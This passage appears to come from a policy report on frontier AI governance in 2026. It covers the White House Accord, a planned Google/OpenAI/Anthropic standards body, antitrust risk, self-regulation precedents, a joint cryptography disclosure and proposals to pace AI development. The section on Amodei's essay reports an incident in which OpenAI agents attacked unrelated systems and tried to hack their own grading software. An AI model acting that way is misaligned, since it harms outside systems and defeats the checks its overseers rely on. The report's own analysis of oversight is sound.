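Some later work fits the Accord's aims without depending on it. In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum published its scale for rating jailbreaks, the kind of shared standard the signatories had agreed to develop. But Forum members Amazon and Microsoft did not sign the Accord, and signatories xAI and Nvidia do not belong to the Forum, so the scale is better evidence of cooperation within the Forum than among the signatories. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had discussed a standards body before the signing, so if they create one, it will be hard to tell whether the Accord made any difference.

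The government could still strengthen the promises. Open Magazine reports that the White House was considering whether to make the agreement legally binding, and Deutscher reports that Trump was thinking of forming a ten-person AI safety committee. A committee with access to the companies' audit reports could tell the public whether each company had put the four layers in place, without publishing the reports.

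Microsoft asks more of government than the Accord does. Its *AI Safety Can’t Wait* (December 2026) calls for strict internal testing and independent assessment, much like two of the Accord's layers, and also for a law requiring government testing of the most advanced models before release. Even a company that means to keep its promises would benefit from a legal requirement over a voluntary one, because it would not have to guess whether its rivals were doing the same tests.

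The signatories could show some progress without waiting for a law. Google's parent company Alphabet, Meta and Nvidia already publish the membership of their board committees, so they could easily state which committee receives the safety audits. Every signatory could name its auditor and say when the last audit ended. Under the six-month timetable that Wang and colleagues proposed, the first reports on the Accord would be due at the end of March 2027. Unless the signatories accept a deadline like this, a company that has not hired an auditor by then can still say it is working on hiring one.

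## The three-lab safety talks of September 2026 and the planned standards authority

On 24 September 2026, five days before the White House Accord, The Information reported that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic wanted to set up their own standards body for frontier AI. This plan is more demanding than the Accord because the three rivals would have to agree on the body's rules, money and staff, while each company can meet most of the Accord's commitments on its own. Outsiders know about the plan from one published proposal, one executive's remarks to reporters and the accounts of unnamed people.

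### From Hassabis's proposal to the September talks

Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed such a body on 14 July 2026 in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. Hassabis took as a model the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which American brokers fund and which polices them under the supervision of a federal agency. The AI version would work roughly like this:

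1. The body sets thresholds on a group of benchmarks. Any model that reaches them counts as frontier, whatever its country of origin, and all other models are exempt.
2. The developer voluntarily shares a frontier model with the body up to 30 days before release.
3. The body works with federal agencies and national laboratories to test the model for dangerous abilities, such as helping with cyberattacks or biological weapons.
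4. Once the tests have proved reliable, a model has to pass them before its developer can release it in the US.

Industry would provide most of the planned standards authority's funding. The authority could also coordinate a slowdown among the frontier labs if the danger became serious enough.

Hassabis had spent months briefing other lab leaders, the Trump administration and European officials, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). He told Axios that the other leaders agreed "at a high level" and that the body should ideally be running before the end of the year. But the leaders disagreed about who should have the final say. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported two days later that Dario Amodei of Anthropic wanted a federal agency that could block releases from its first day. Sam Altman of OpenAI preferred a US-led international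 forum that would certify both countries and companies.

Amodei published an essay on 12 September calling for slower AI development. Two days later, Altman wrote that OpenAI did not need to wait for new laws before starting work on common safety requirements. On 15 September, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's global policy chief, told reporters in Washington that OpenAI had already spent several weeks working on safety with Anthropic and Google, which would mean the talks began before Amodei's essay. Spokespeople for Anthropic and Google did not immediately respond to requests for comment, according to a Bloomberg story that Claims Journal republished.

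### How one remark became an agreement

Lehane said that OpenAI was working with two rivals. Within a day, some headlines described all three companies as working together, and one said they had agreed to do so.

The news agency AFP attributed the claim to OpenAI in its first sentence, but the headline in The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026), states it as fact. The photo caption on the same page says only that the companies are "exploring" such a body. Geo News (2026) used the same headline and opening sentence. The summary below CNA's headline, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google working to create AI standards body* (2026), says the companies are "considering" the idea.

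Kitson's retelling of Bloomberg's story used the strongest wording, "agree to collaborate". The article ends with a credit to another outlet, Business AM, so it is probably based on that outlet's retelling. Bloomberg reported Lehane's view that the companies did not need an exemption from competition law to coordinate on safety. Kitson's article changed this to say that collective safety "outweighs the need" for one, which could mean that the companies needed an exemption and were going ahead without it.

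Bloomberg and AFP separately reported OpenAI's claim. Their reports are good evidence that OpenAI made the claim but much weaker evidence that it is true, since both relied on OpenAI.

Counting repeated reports of one remark as independent evidence can greatly inflate an outsider's confidence. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an outsider starts with even odds that the talks were real and thinks Lehane's remark is four times as likely if they were real as if they were not. That is a likelihood ratio of 4, and it raises the odds to 4 to 1, or 80 percent. If the outsider reads the remark in five outlets and mistakes them for five independent sources, the odds instead become 4⁵ to 1, or 1,024 to 1, which is 99.9 percent. The four extra articles should have added almost nothing, but the mistake is easy to make when the headlines don't name OpenAI as the source.

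### Which reports had their own sources

The Information's first article on the talks, which cited people familiar with them, was apparently online by 13 September, two days before Lehane's briefing. This makes it better corroboration than any of the later headlines. It is less valuable if those people worked at OpenAI, because the article and the briefing would then both reflect OpenAI's account.

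In a July interview, two months before OpenAI said it was working on the idea, Google DeepMind's chief executive, Hassabis, described briefing rival leaders on it. His account is useful evidence because it came from a different company. Anthropic and Google had an obvious chance to deny Lehane's remark, and neither is known to have done so. Together, these facts make it very likely that the labs were in contact, but they don't show that the labs exchanged anything more than opinions.

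The second article in The Information, on 24 September, went much further than Lehane's remark, reporting that the three companies hoped to launch the body by the end of the year or early in 2027, without government oversight. Four days later, The Next Web published Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026), which repeats the story, gives the body's tentative name, and warns that the site had "not independently verified the report".

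The Information is paywalled, so many people will know its story only from retellings. One of the fullest is *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* ("Report: Google, OpenAI and Anthropic move to set up an AI safety organisation, launching as early as the end of this year"), by the Chinese journalist 李. A retelling can supply details, but it repeats any error in the original.

### What the authority would do

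According to 李, the planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA) would support outside testing of models before release and write rules for how developers report safety and security incidents. It would also specify how labs should carry out their earlier voluntary promises and set qualifications for independent auditors.

Some of this would fill gaps in the Accord, which does not specify how much an outside auditor must see. A common standard could require, for instance, that an auditor have access to the model for six weeks and interview staff without a manager present. Audits of different labs would then be comparable.

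In September, the working group had not decided whether SAFA should test models itself. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) already does some testing, but some members thought it lacked the resources to keep up. The group also had not decided who could join. It did not expect the first round of assessments to cover Meta or many developers of open models, though the standards might apply to them later if their models became capable enough.

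The biggest change from July is that SAFA would have no government supervisor. The White House had drafted an order for a public-private body, but the effort stalled. 李 attributes this to public opposition from Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia, while Stan reports that the order lacked support inside the administration. Both may be right. According to 李's summary, the White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before the government became more involved. If so, officials know about the talks and could confirm them.

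Without a supervisor, the comparison with FINRA is much weaker. Brokers who deal with the American public generally have to belong to FINRA, which can fine them or bar them from the industry. A lab that disliked one of SAFA's standards could leave. SAFA's founders could write penalties into a contract, but Stan notes that they had not set out any enforcement powers.

There is also some reason to doubt that another organisation would help. One person who had worked on matters involving the Frontier Model Forum said that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to public concern by creating a new institution. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* lists nine standards bodies and industry groups that the company has helped found or takes part in. To be useful, SAFA would need powers that these groups lack.

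### How outsiders could tell that it exists

As of early December 2026, SAFA was still a plan. The three companies had not announced a launch, but the earliest target date had not yet passed. The table lists signs that anyone could check.

| Sign | Where to look | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Registration | A state company register, or a statement by a host organisation | The labs had announced none |
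| Charter | The body's own website | The labs had published none |
| Budget | Pledges by each lab, and later the body's tax return | The labs had published no figures |
| Named staff | An announcement that the person appointed also confirms | Unnamed people had listed candidates |
| Membership rules | The charter or an application form | The working group was undecided in September |
| First standard | A dated text stating which models it covers | The labs had published none |

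Of these signs, SAFA's budget would be much better evidence than its registration. Anyone can register a non-profit cheaply, but the budget would show whether SAFA had enough money for the large-scale testing that Hassabis wanted. If it had only the $1 million or so that the Frontier Model Forum spent in its first year, it could write standards but could hardly test frontier models.

Reports about staff can name people who may never be appointed. 李 names several people the working group had discussed for senior posts, including Condoleezza Rice, a former US secretary of state, and Arati Prabhakar, who directed science policy in the Biden White House. The group was considering Beth Barnes, founder of the testing organisation METR, as a scientific adviser. But it had not formally approached everyone on the list, and some may no longer have been under consideration. 金融界's *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局*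 (2026) ("Google, OpenAI and Anthropic said to be setting up AI safety standards body") reports that the companies had contacted Sriram Krishnan, a former White House adviser on AI, about becoming chief executive. Krishnan could confirm or deny this, so it is easier to check than a general claim that the companies are making progress.

The most persuasive sign that SAFA's standards have an effect would be a founder giving something up to meet one, for example if Google delayed a model because it had failed a SAFA test. If the first standard only required practices that all three labs already followed, they could adopt it without changing anything.

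OpenAI had already given an example of a minimal public record with the Appia Foundation, which it helped found. Appia plans to turn international AI standards into criteria that outside assessors can use. OpenAI names the organisation, describes what it will produce and identifies its host, the Linux Foundation. These details don't show that Appia will achieve much, but they let an outsider ask the Linux Foundation whether it exists instead of relying on unnamed people.

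It is too early to count the missing record on SAFA as evidence against it. The Frontier Model Forum took about eight months from its launch to hire a second employee. SAFA was only a reported plan in late September, so it might well have no staff in December. If none of the signs had appeared by spring 2027, when the whole target period had passed, it would be reasonable to conclude that the plan had stalled or changed.

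### Why competition law makes rivals cautious

American antitrust law prohibits agreements between companies that unreasonably restrain trade. Companies that break it risk large fines, and customers or competitors can sue for three times their losses. Managers therefore have good reason to avoid discussing product plans with rival companies, even when they are worried about safety.

Such an agreement can be illegal even if its motive is good. The National Society of Professional Engineers once barred its members from bidding against each other on price, arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The US Supreme Court rejected this defence in 1978. The ruling would worry a lawyer at an AI lab, because the main case for slowing AI development together is also that competition makes labs careless.

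Common standards usually carry less legal risk, since courts weigh their benefits against any harm to competition. But companies can abuse them. In a case the Supreme Court decided in 1988, makers of steel electrical conduit had recruited about 230 people to join a fire-safety association and vote against plastic conduit. The vote kept plastic conduit out of an influential electrical code, and a plastics company won $3.8 million in damages, tripled under antitrust law. A frontier AI standard could do similar harm if, for example, the founders wrote it so that no developer of open models could comply.

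OpenAI and Anthropic appeared to disagree about whether they needed protection from such lawsuits. Information Age's *AI giants 'want cartel-like policy', former OpenAI exec says* (2026) reported that Amodei had asked for "a narrow waiver" so that labs could coordinate a slowdown. Lehane and Altman, however, said that OpenAI could begin safety work without one.

They could both be right, because they were talking about different activities. If two labs agree on a test for whether a model can help someone make a weapon, each can still release its next model as soon as that model passes. But if they agree that neither will release a stronger model before June, customers must wait and the labs avoid competing in the meantime, which is much closer to what a cartel does. Lehane cited airlines as a precedent for cooperation, but airlines share safety data without agreeing to limit flights.

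Dropping government oversight may also have increased the legal risk. Courts have sometimes protected self-regulation in the securities industry from antitrust claims because a federal agency supervises it, but SAFA could not make that argument. A 2004 law gives standards bodies more limited protection. If a body has notified the government, plaintiffs can recover only their actual losses from it. The body must be open to the parties its standards affect and balance their interests, and the protection doesn't cover participating companies. The government publishes these notices, so if SAFA filed one, outsiders would have another public sign that it existed.

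Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, have proposed a narrow exemption. According to Claims Journal, it would let AI companies share information about loss of control over AI systems, cyber and biological threats, and attempts by Chinese companies to extract data. It would help most with the kind of warnings labs already exchange through the Frontier Model Forum, whose director asked Congress in June for clearer legal guidance. Amodei wanted labs to be able to agree to slow down, which the exemption, as described, would not allow.

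An unnamed person told Bloomberg in September that the senators' proposal had become part of the annual defence bill. That would improve its chances, because Congress passes a defence bill almost every year, though negotiators often remove provisions before the final vote. Bloomberg still judged that no AI proposal was likely to pass before the end of 2026. As of early December, there was no public sign that the exemption had become law.

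Legal scholars and campaigners disagree about how much the law should change. In *Antitrust and AI's Threat to Humanity*, Hovenkamp (2026) argues against relying on existing law to deal with dangerous AI products once they cause harm. If such enforcement worked well enough, Hovenkamp argues, it would be hard to explain why so many private organisations set standards in advance for things like building materials. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption "a ruse" and propose their own structure for safety talks.

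### The "cartel" charge

The sharpest criticism came on 13 September from Aidan Gomez, chief executive of Cohere, a smaller Canadian competitor. In Cohere's *Who Gets to Define the Rules for AI?*, he called the leading American labs "a cartel by any other name". Gomez accepted that AI needs safeguards but objected to a few dominant companies writing the rules and deciding how fast AI should advance.

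Gomez's main example is the credit-rating industry. In 1975, the US financial regulator gave official status to three rating agencies without publishing criteria for others to earn it. The companies whose bonds they rated paid their fees. There were still only three agencies with this status 25 years later, and they went on to give top ratings to the mortgage securities behind the financial crisis. Gomez also cites an exemption from European competition law that car makers won in 1985 by arguing that cars were too complex and dangerous for anyone to be allowed to sell and repair them.

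The rating agencies are a warning for SAFA because it plans to set qualifications for auditors. If those qualifications are secret or very hard to meet, a few firms could end up auditing every lab. Publishing the criteria would reduce that risk. The labs would presumably pay their auditors, so an auditor that gave a harsh verdict might lose a large part of its income. SAFA could reduce this pressure by collecting the fees and assigning auditors itself, so that a lab could not replace one it disliked.

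Cohere has a commercial interest in Gomez's argument, which is a reason to check it carefully but doesn't make it wrong. The company sells AI systems to banks, telecommunications companies and defence ministries, in competition with the three labs. Under Hassabis's design, a company without a frontier model would be exempt from the tests, so Cohere might not have to pay for them. But Hassabis told Axios that the frontier label would be a "prestige kind of asset". Customers might come to prefer tested models, which would hurt a company that had no say in the tests.

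Other critics had less to gain. Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission, which helps enforce competition law, said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for new regulations and an antitrust exemption together. Zack Kass, a former OpenAI executive, accused the leading companies of wanting "cartel-like policy", according to Information Age. Kass also thought that AI needed coordinated safety work, and predicted that the labs would agree to it partly because they were unpopular and "need a win". Labs with that motive would announce a standards body even if they didn't expect it to restrain them.

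The labs have answered some of these points, though not always in reply to Gomez. The day after Gomez's post, Altman wrote that OpenAI would not wait for an exemption. This removes part of the complaint for OpenAI but not for Anthropic. Altman also said that no company or country should gain "too much power" from AI. Hassabis's July proposal would put independent experts and representatives of open-source developers on the board, and any organisation could qualify as a frontier lab by building a good enough model. It is unclear how much of this design remains in SAFA.

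Neither answer settles who would write the standards, which was Gomez's main point. He objects to leaving "a small group of companies in Silicon Valley" in charge (Winnipeg Free Press, *Silicon Valley shouldn’t self-regulate on AI safety, Cohere CEO says*, 2026). Gadinis, in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right* (2026), argues for an alternative to a White House regulator, with standard-setting and auditing independent of both the administration and the companies.

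SAFA's membership rules and first standard would help show whether Gomez was right. Google could easily afford a requirement to spend $20 million on outside tests, but the same requirement could put a small developer out of business. Axios also noted that the three labs already have the lawyers and security teams to get through a complicated certification process. The standard would look much less like a cartel's work if it sometimes delayed the founders' own models and scaled smaller companies' fees to their size.

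### What happened when chemical companies regulated themselves

The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme is a well-studied example of self-regulation without penalties. The American industry's trade association adopted it in 1989 in response to the December 1984 toxic gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, which killed thousands of people. To belong to the association, companies had to follow six codes containing more than 100 management practices, covering areas such as pollution prevention and emergency planning. In the programme's early years, companies assessed their own progress, and the association did not publish each company's results.

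In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested whether the programme worked. They used the reports on toxic chemical releases that American plants must file with the government, covering 1987 to 1996, which included years before and after the programme began. They weighted each chemical by how poisonous it is, then compared each plant's releases with their estimate of what was normal for a plant of its size and line of business. A plant that released more than the estimate was dirtier than expected.

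King and Lenox compared plants whose owners belonged to the programme with plants whose owners did not. The members' plants tended to be dirtier to begin with. After the programme started, they improved more slowly than non-members' plants, relative to other plants of their kind. A later study by Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger (2013) estimated that participation raised a plant's toxicity-weighted air pollution by 15.9 percent compared with similar plants outside the programme.

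King and Lenox suspected opportunism, because a company with a bad record gains the most from joining a respected programme and, if nobody checks, can enjoy the better reputation without paying for improvements. Their study can't fully rule out other explanations, since companies chose whether to join and members may have faced harder clean-up problems. The slower improvement also doesn't mean members polluted more than before. But the results don't support the idea that a shared code and pressure from other members are enough.

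Outsiders could check the chemical companies' promises against government data on emissions, but there is no equivalent public record of how often AI safeguards fail. If SAFA's members improved more slowly than other developers, outsiders probably wouldn't notice. SAFA's planned rules on incident reports could start to provide such a record, but only if it published the reports or at least the totals.

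### Why the nuclear industry did better

American nuclear operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after the accident at Three Mile Island. INPO also belongs to the industry it oversees, but it sends teams to inspect each plant, typically about every two years, and grades the plant on what they find. The teams include experienced staff from other operators. Chief executives learn how their plants compare with the others, and a poor grade can raise what a plant pays for insurance.

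Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the standard study of INPO, emphasises that the operators shared a fate, because another serious accident at any plant might have turned the public against all of them. They also faced a federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which could close a plant.

At the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, INPO had far more influence once the government regulator had acted. INPO had criticised the plant's management for years without getting the changes it wanted. In 1987, the NRC shut the plant down after learning that operators had been sleeping in the control room. INPO then told the owner's board that the company's reform plans were inadequate, and the company's senior leaders soon left.

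INPO, which keeps its grades confidential, also shows that a self-regulator can be useful without publishing everything. Outsiders don't have to rely on INPO alone, because the NRC inspects the same plants and publishes its findings. CAISI could provide a similar outside check on SAFA if it tested some of the same models and was free to report its findings. It would also need the power to delay a release. Hassabis's plan would eventually have created that power, but the September version left it out.

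The comparison with INPO is limited because the AI labs compete more directly than nuclear operators did. Most nuclear operators in 1979 sold electricity in separate regions, so they lost very little business by helping another plant. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic sell similar products to the same customers, and a lab that finds a rival's model unsafe can gain if the finding delays that model's release. SAFA would therefore need inspectors from outside the labs, whereas INPO could borrow them from its members.

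## The December 2026 joint statement on cryptography

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI published a joint statement about weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Their researchers had "separately" found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models, and the companies had reported them to the US government. The companies did not name the affected methods, and they are withholding how and exactly when they found the weaknesses. They also promised to move their own systems to newer standards in the first half of 2027.

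Both companies signed the joint statement, and two governments have confirmed parts of it, whereas outsiders know about the planned standards authority mostly from unnamed sources. But the evidence behind the statement is secret, so the public has to decide how far to trust the officials who have seen it.

Common encryption methods depend on mathematical problems that are easy to set and extremely hard to solve. RSA, for example, is secure only as long as nobody can quickly work out which two large prime numbers multiply to give a much larger one. A mathematical weakness gives an attacker a shortcut, which may save so little work that the method stays safe in practice, or may break it completely. Post-quantum cryptography relies on different problems, chosen to resist even quantum computers. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) sets the main post-quantum standards.

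### A week of confusing warnings

On 30 November, Anthropic published a theoretical attack on lattice cryptography, the mathematics behind the new post-quantum standards. Two days later, the NSA (the main US code-breaking and eavesdropping agency) and two other federal bodies announced that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptography currently in use". The agencies did not name the companies or the methods. The same day, eight technology companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, backed a faster switch to post-quantum standards, Paoletto reports in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*.

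Matishak and Martin (2026) pointed out in *Feds* that it was not clear at first whether the government's warning referred to Anthropic's published work. Bitcoin, which depends on cryptography, fell sharply. The Financial Times then linked the warning to the two labs on 3 December, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*.

Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026) write in *The world is not ending* that the labs and the Trump administration issued coordinated statements on 5 December to ease these fears. The White House shared the labs' text alongside a statement by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Clayton called on the companies to act responsibly, as they had promised in the White House Accord, but did not vouch for any particular claim about the discoveries.

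### Which claims the public can check

| Claim | Can the public check it? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Both labs stand behind the text | Yes, now | Each published it on its own site, with the same opening paragraphs except for the order of the names |
| They reported weaknesses to the US government | Mostly, now | The US notices of 2 December confirm that AI companies did so, without naming them |
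| The weaknesses are real | Only through governments | Britain's cybersecurity agency calls the discovery "valid" |
| They have nothing to do with the lattice papers | Only through governments | The British agency also says that the two are separate |
| The post-quantum standards are unaffected | Partly, now | The NSA still tells operators of classified systems to adopt them |
| The labs will move their own systems in the first half of 2027 | Partly, later | Outsiders can examine public servers but not internal systems |
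| They found the weaknesses separately and reported them promptly | No | The labs are withholding the dates and methods |
| They restricted access to the findings and tightened security | No | The labs gave no details |

The claim about post-quantum standards has fairly good support. NIST (2026) said on 3 December that it remained confident in them, but Soghoian (2026) argues in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* that the statement seems to cover only Anthropic's published research. The NSA's advice is better evidence, because the agency knows about the private disclosures and would put its own government's secrets at risk by recommending standards it believed the new findings had weakened.

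The labs also wrote that the weaknesses "have always existed". This is true of any flaw in mathematics, so readers learn little about these ones from it. But someone else could have found them first, and Soghoian asks whether the NSA already knew about them.

By July 2027, anyone will be able to connect to the labs' websites and APIs and see which encryption methods the servers offer. But the labs did not list the systems they plan to move, so outsiders won't be able to tell whether the move is complete. The deadline is still useful evidence that the labs consider the weaknesses serious, because a rushed upgrade is expensive and can cause outages, and Britain's target for its highest-priority systems is the end of 2030. However, Google and Mozilla also sped up their plans after the government's warning, so a lab could keep this promise without having discovered anything itself.

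### What the labs had to tell each other

The statement describes a shared disclosure, timed in consultation with the government, but no joint research. Each lab made its own discovery, and each promised to upgrade its own systems and to stop its own models from helping with new attacks.

To publish the statement, each lab had to learn that the other had found something, and the two had to agree on the wording and a date. They could have done this without exchanging any mathematics. Suppose Alder and Birch, the two invented labs, each report a weakness to the NSA, and the NSA tells each lab that the other has made a similar report. Their lawyers then swap drafts, with each lab vouching only for its own finding. The resulting statement could read exactly like the real one.

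The real labs may have shared more. Both signed a statement that the new standards "do not share the same weaknesses", so each would be embarrassed if the other's discovery affected those standards. A careful lab would have asked for a summary of its rival's result, or at least an assurance from the NSA. But neither the labs' statement nor the US notices describes such an exchange or specifies whether the labs found the same weakness.

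Some coverage made the discoveries sound more independent than the labs had claimed. Caputo and colleagues wrote that researchers at the two companies "independently discovered" the weaknesses, and so did Johnson (2026) in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*. The labs wrote "separately", which is a weaker claim. If Birch's researchers hear a rumour that Alder has weakened a particular method, they know where to look, and they might then find the same flaw separately but not independently. The labs could have shown when they made their findings, without revealing them, by publishing hash commitments, which are digital fingerprints of secret documents.

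The case therefore gives strong evidence that the labs were in contact, but very little that they exchanged anything beyond the text of the statement. Each lab had a reason to move faster because of what its own model had found, whether or not it ever spoke to its rival, so the earlier upgrade date may not be a result of their contact.

### What a government's confirmation adds

A government can examine evidence that would help attackers if it were public. Government review is especially useful for mathematics, because a skilled reader can check every step of an argument no matter who supplied it. According to Soghoian, the NSA claims to employ more mathematicians than anyone else in the US, so it also has the staff to check such arguments.

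A government's statement is weaker evidence about how the discoveries came about, because only the labs know whether their researchers had heard about each other's work. The NSA knows when each report arrived and how similar the reports were. It has published neither fact, though both would help outsiders judge whether the discoveries were made "separately".

Ollie Whitehouse, the chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), told journalists on 3 December, "That discovery is new, and that discovery is valid" (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). The NCSC had learned of the discovery from its US partner through classified channels, and Whitehouse referred questions about who made it to the NSA. Britain has therefore confirmed that a real discovery exists, but not that Anthropic and OpenAI made it.

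The value of this confirmation depends on whether British experts checked the mathematics themselves, which Whitehouse's reported remarks don't make clear. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an agency that checks always calls a true discovery valid and calls a false one valid 5 percent of the time. Its confirmation has a likelihood ratio of 20. An agency that simply repeats the NSA's verdict would call the discovery valid whether or not it was, so its confirmation has a ratio of 1. An outsider who thinks these two possibilities are equally likely would estimate a 52.5 percent chance of a false discovery being called valid, which lowers the ratio to about 1.9. With these numbers, the NCSC's confirmation would be roughly ten times as strong if it said that its own mathematicians had verified the result.

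Other British statements add little. *Britain says AI advances pose encryption threat* (The News International, 2026) reports that the prime minister's office said it agreed with the NSA's assessment, and the NCSC's written notice builds on the American advisory. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes a post by Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, who wrote that his company had been "briefed on something" and called it "a big deal". Prince did not say who gave the briefing, so his post may not be a separate source either.

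Governments also have their own interests. President Trump had ordered a faster move to post-quantum cryptography in June, and an alarming discovery helps officials persuade reluctant organisations to pay for it. In their statement, the three agencies also praise the administration's "unprecedented level of partnership" with AI companies. But inventing a discovery would be very risky for officials. They had briefed an allied government, and the lie would be hard to maintain as more experts learned the details.

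Soghoian understands that the experts who know the details are sworn to secrecy and could lose access to the findings if they spoke out. Outsiders therefore can't infer much from the silence of academic cryptographers, who might normally object to an exaggerated claim.

### Why the two American notices sound different

The NSA issued two notices on 2 December, one alone and one with two other agencies. In its own notice, it told operators of national security systems to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography, and described the discoveries, alongside quantum computing, as a "significant threat". In the joint notice, the agencies said that recent AI advances did not present an "immediate and widespread threat". Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always*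 (2026).

Both notices may be accurate. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) explains that the more urgent one was for people who run classified and military networks, and that it came shortly before a 1 January deadline for those systems. An adversary can copy encrypted messages today and decrypt them years later, so a military secret that must last 20 years may be in danger from an attack that nobody can carry out yet, even though a shopper's card payment is safe. The calmer notice also rules out only a threat that is both immediate and widespread, not one that is narrow or some years away.

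Both notices mention the discoveries, so the difference in tone hardly affects the evidence that the discoveries exist. But it makes the government a poor guide to how serious they are. The three agencies reached their reassuring view "in consultation with these technology companies", so that view is not independent of the labs. When the labs later wrote that there was no immediate threat to the public, they may have been repeating a judgement they had helped the government make.

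Without details, experts looked for clues to the severity. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains widely used cryptographic software, inferred from the NSA's guidance that common 256-bit elliptic curves, which secure websites and cryptocurrencies, were "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought". Bruce Schneier, a security writer, heard from a source that one of them was broken, but noted that cryptographers use the word differently from most people. Matishak and Martin point out that the guidance does not describe any of these methods as broken, and that none were approved for national security systems anyway. Geller (2026), in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, reported that experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption.

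The NCSC's response suggests that the danger is real but not urgent for most people. It called the discovery valid and insisted that organisations meet its deadlines, but it did not bring those deadlines forward.

### The pause that the labs did not mention

On 6 December, Reuters reported that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had paused AI-powered cryptography research at the NSA's request. The story, carried by Geo News as *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), cites two unnamed people. Google had largely stopped in November, and one source said Anthropic's research had been on hold since October. The NSA was also considering whether to require security clearances for sensitive work and a first look at any significant findings.

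The joint statement does not mention a pause. The labs argue in it that slowing legitimate research won't prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries. Johnson interprets this as opposition to restrictions on the labs' work. OpenAI referred Reuters to the joint statement, while the NSA, Anthropic and Google did not respond. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said on a podcast that the government was right to decide "who sees what when". His remark is consistent with the report but does not confirm that the NSA asked for a pause.

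If the report is right, three rivals held back the same kind of research at about the same time. Each may have done so only because it agreed to a request from the same agency, although from the outside this would look like cooperation. The labs' secrecy would also be weaker evidence of their own caution, because the NSA may have insisted on it.

The pause would also make the government less independent as a source. The NSA would be vouching for the discoveries while influencing what the labs could study and consulting them on what to disclose. British experts could check the mathematics for themselves, so the NSA's role is not a good reason to doubt it. The labs' account of their own conduct calls for more care, because the agency best placed to correct it helped decide what the public would hear. The NSA could confirm whether it requested a pause, and when, without revealing anything about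 the weaknesses.

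## Promises to slow down and evaluators working inside the labs

The reported pause in cryptography research covered one narrow field and came at a government agency's request. In the second half of 2026, lab employees and executives called for pacing AI development as a whole. Outsiders can hardly tell whether a lab has slowed down, because they rarely know what it is training or when it had planned to start. The best-known proposal therefore included putting outside evaluators inside the labs to check.

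### The letter and the two essays

The petition "Pacing the Frontier" appeared on 28 July 2026 with more than 1,100 signatures from AI company employees and later passed 1,200. The signatories asked the US government to back an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the work of building their successors. OpenAI had helped shape the wording, but the signatories could not commit their employers to anything.

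In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because labs were using it to build more AI. The second was the Hugging Face incident, in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack the software that graded their work. The damage was minimal, but Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could spread across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

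Under Amodei's proposal, companies would keep training models but take enough time to make them safe, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had. The plan had three steps:

1. Each frontier lab gives a team of outside evaluators continuing access like an employee's. Anthropic committed to this step immediately, without waiting for its rivals.
2. Labs in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress. Some of this would need government help for legal reasons.
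3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, taking into account how hard it is to verify compliance.

Amodei thought a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to reveal much about how a dangerous one might behave. Researchers can learn a lot from today's models, so an extra year or two could be very useful.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) followed in November with five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that builds AI, and pacing. Under the speed limit, a lab might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei still opposed a general pause.

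### Endorsing a slowdown, acting alone and acting together

Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk backed the September call, according to Axios. With Amodei, that made four leaders of rival labs in favour of slowing down. But endorsing a slowdown that depends on everyone else commits a lab to little. A lab head who intended to race could give the same endorsement, confident that the others would never agree on terms.

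| Kind of support | Example from 2026 | What it shows about cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| Endorsement | Altman, Hassabis and Musk back Amodei's call | The leaders agree in public on a general aim |
| Action by one lab | Anthropic delays a training run | One lab may have given something up, whatever its rivals do |
| Coordinated action | No public example of labs agreeing to slow down together | Each lab slows down because the others do, on terms they have agreed |

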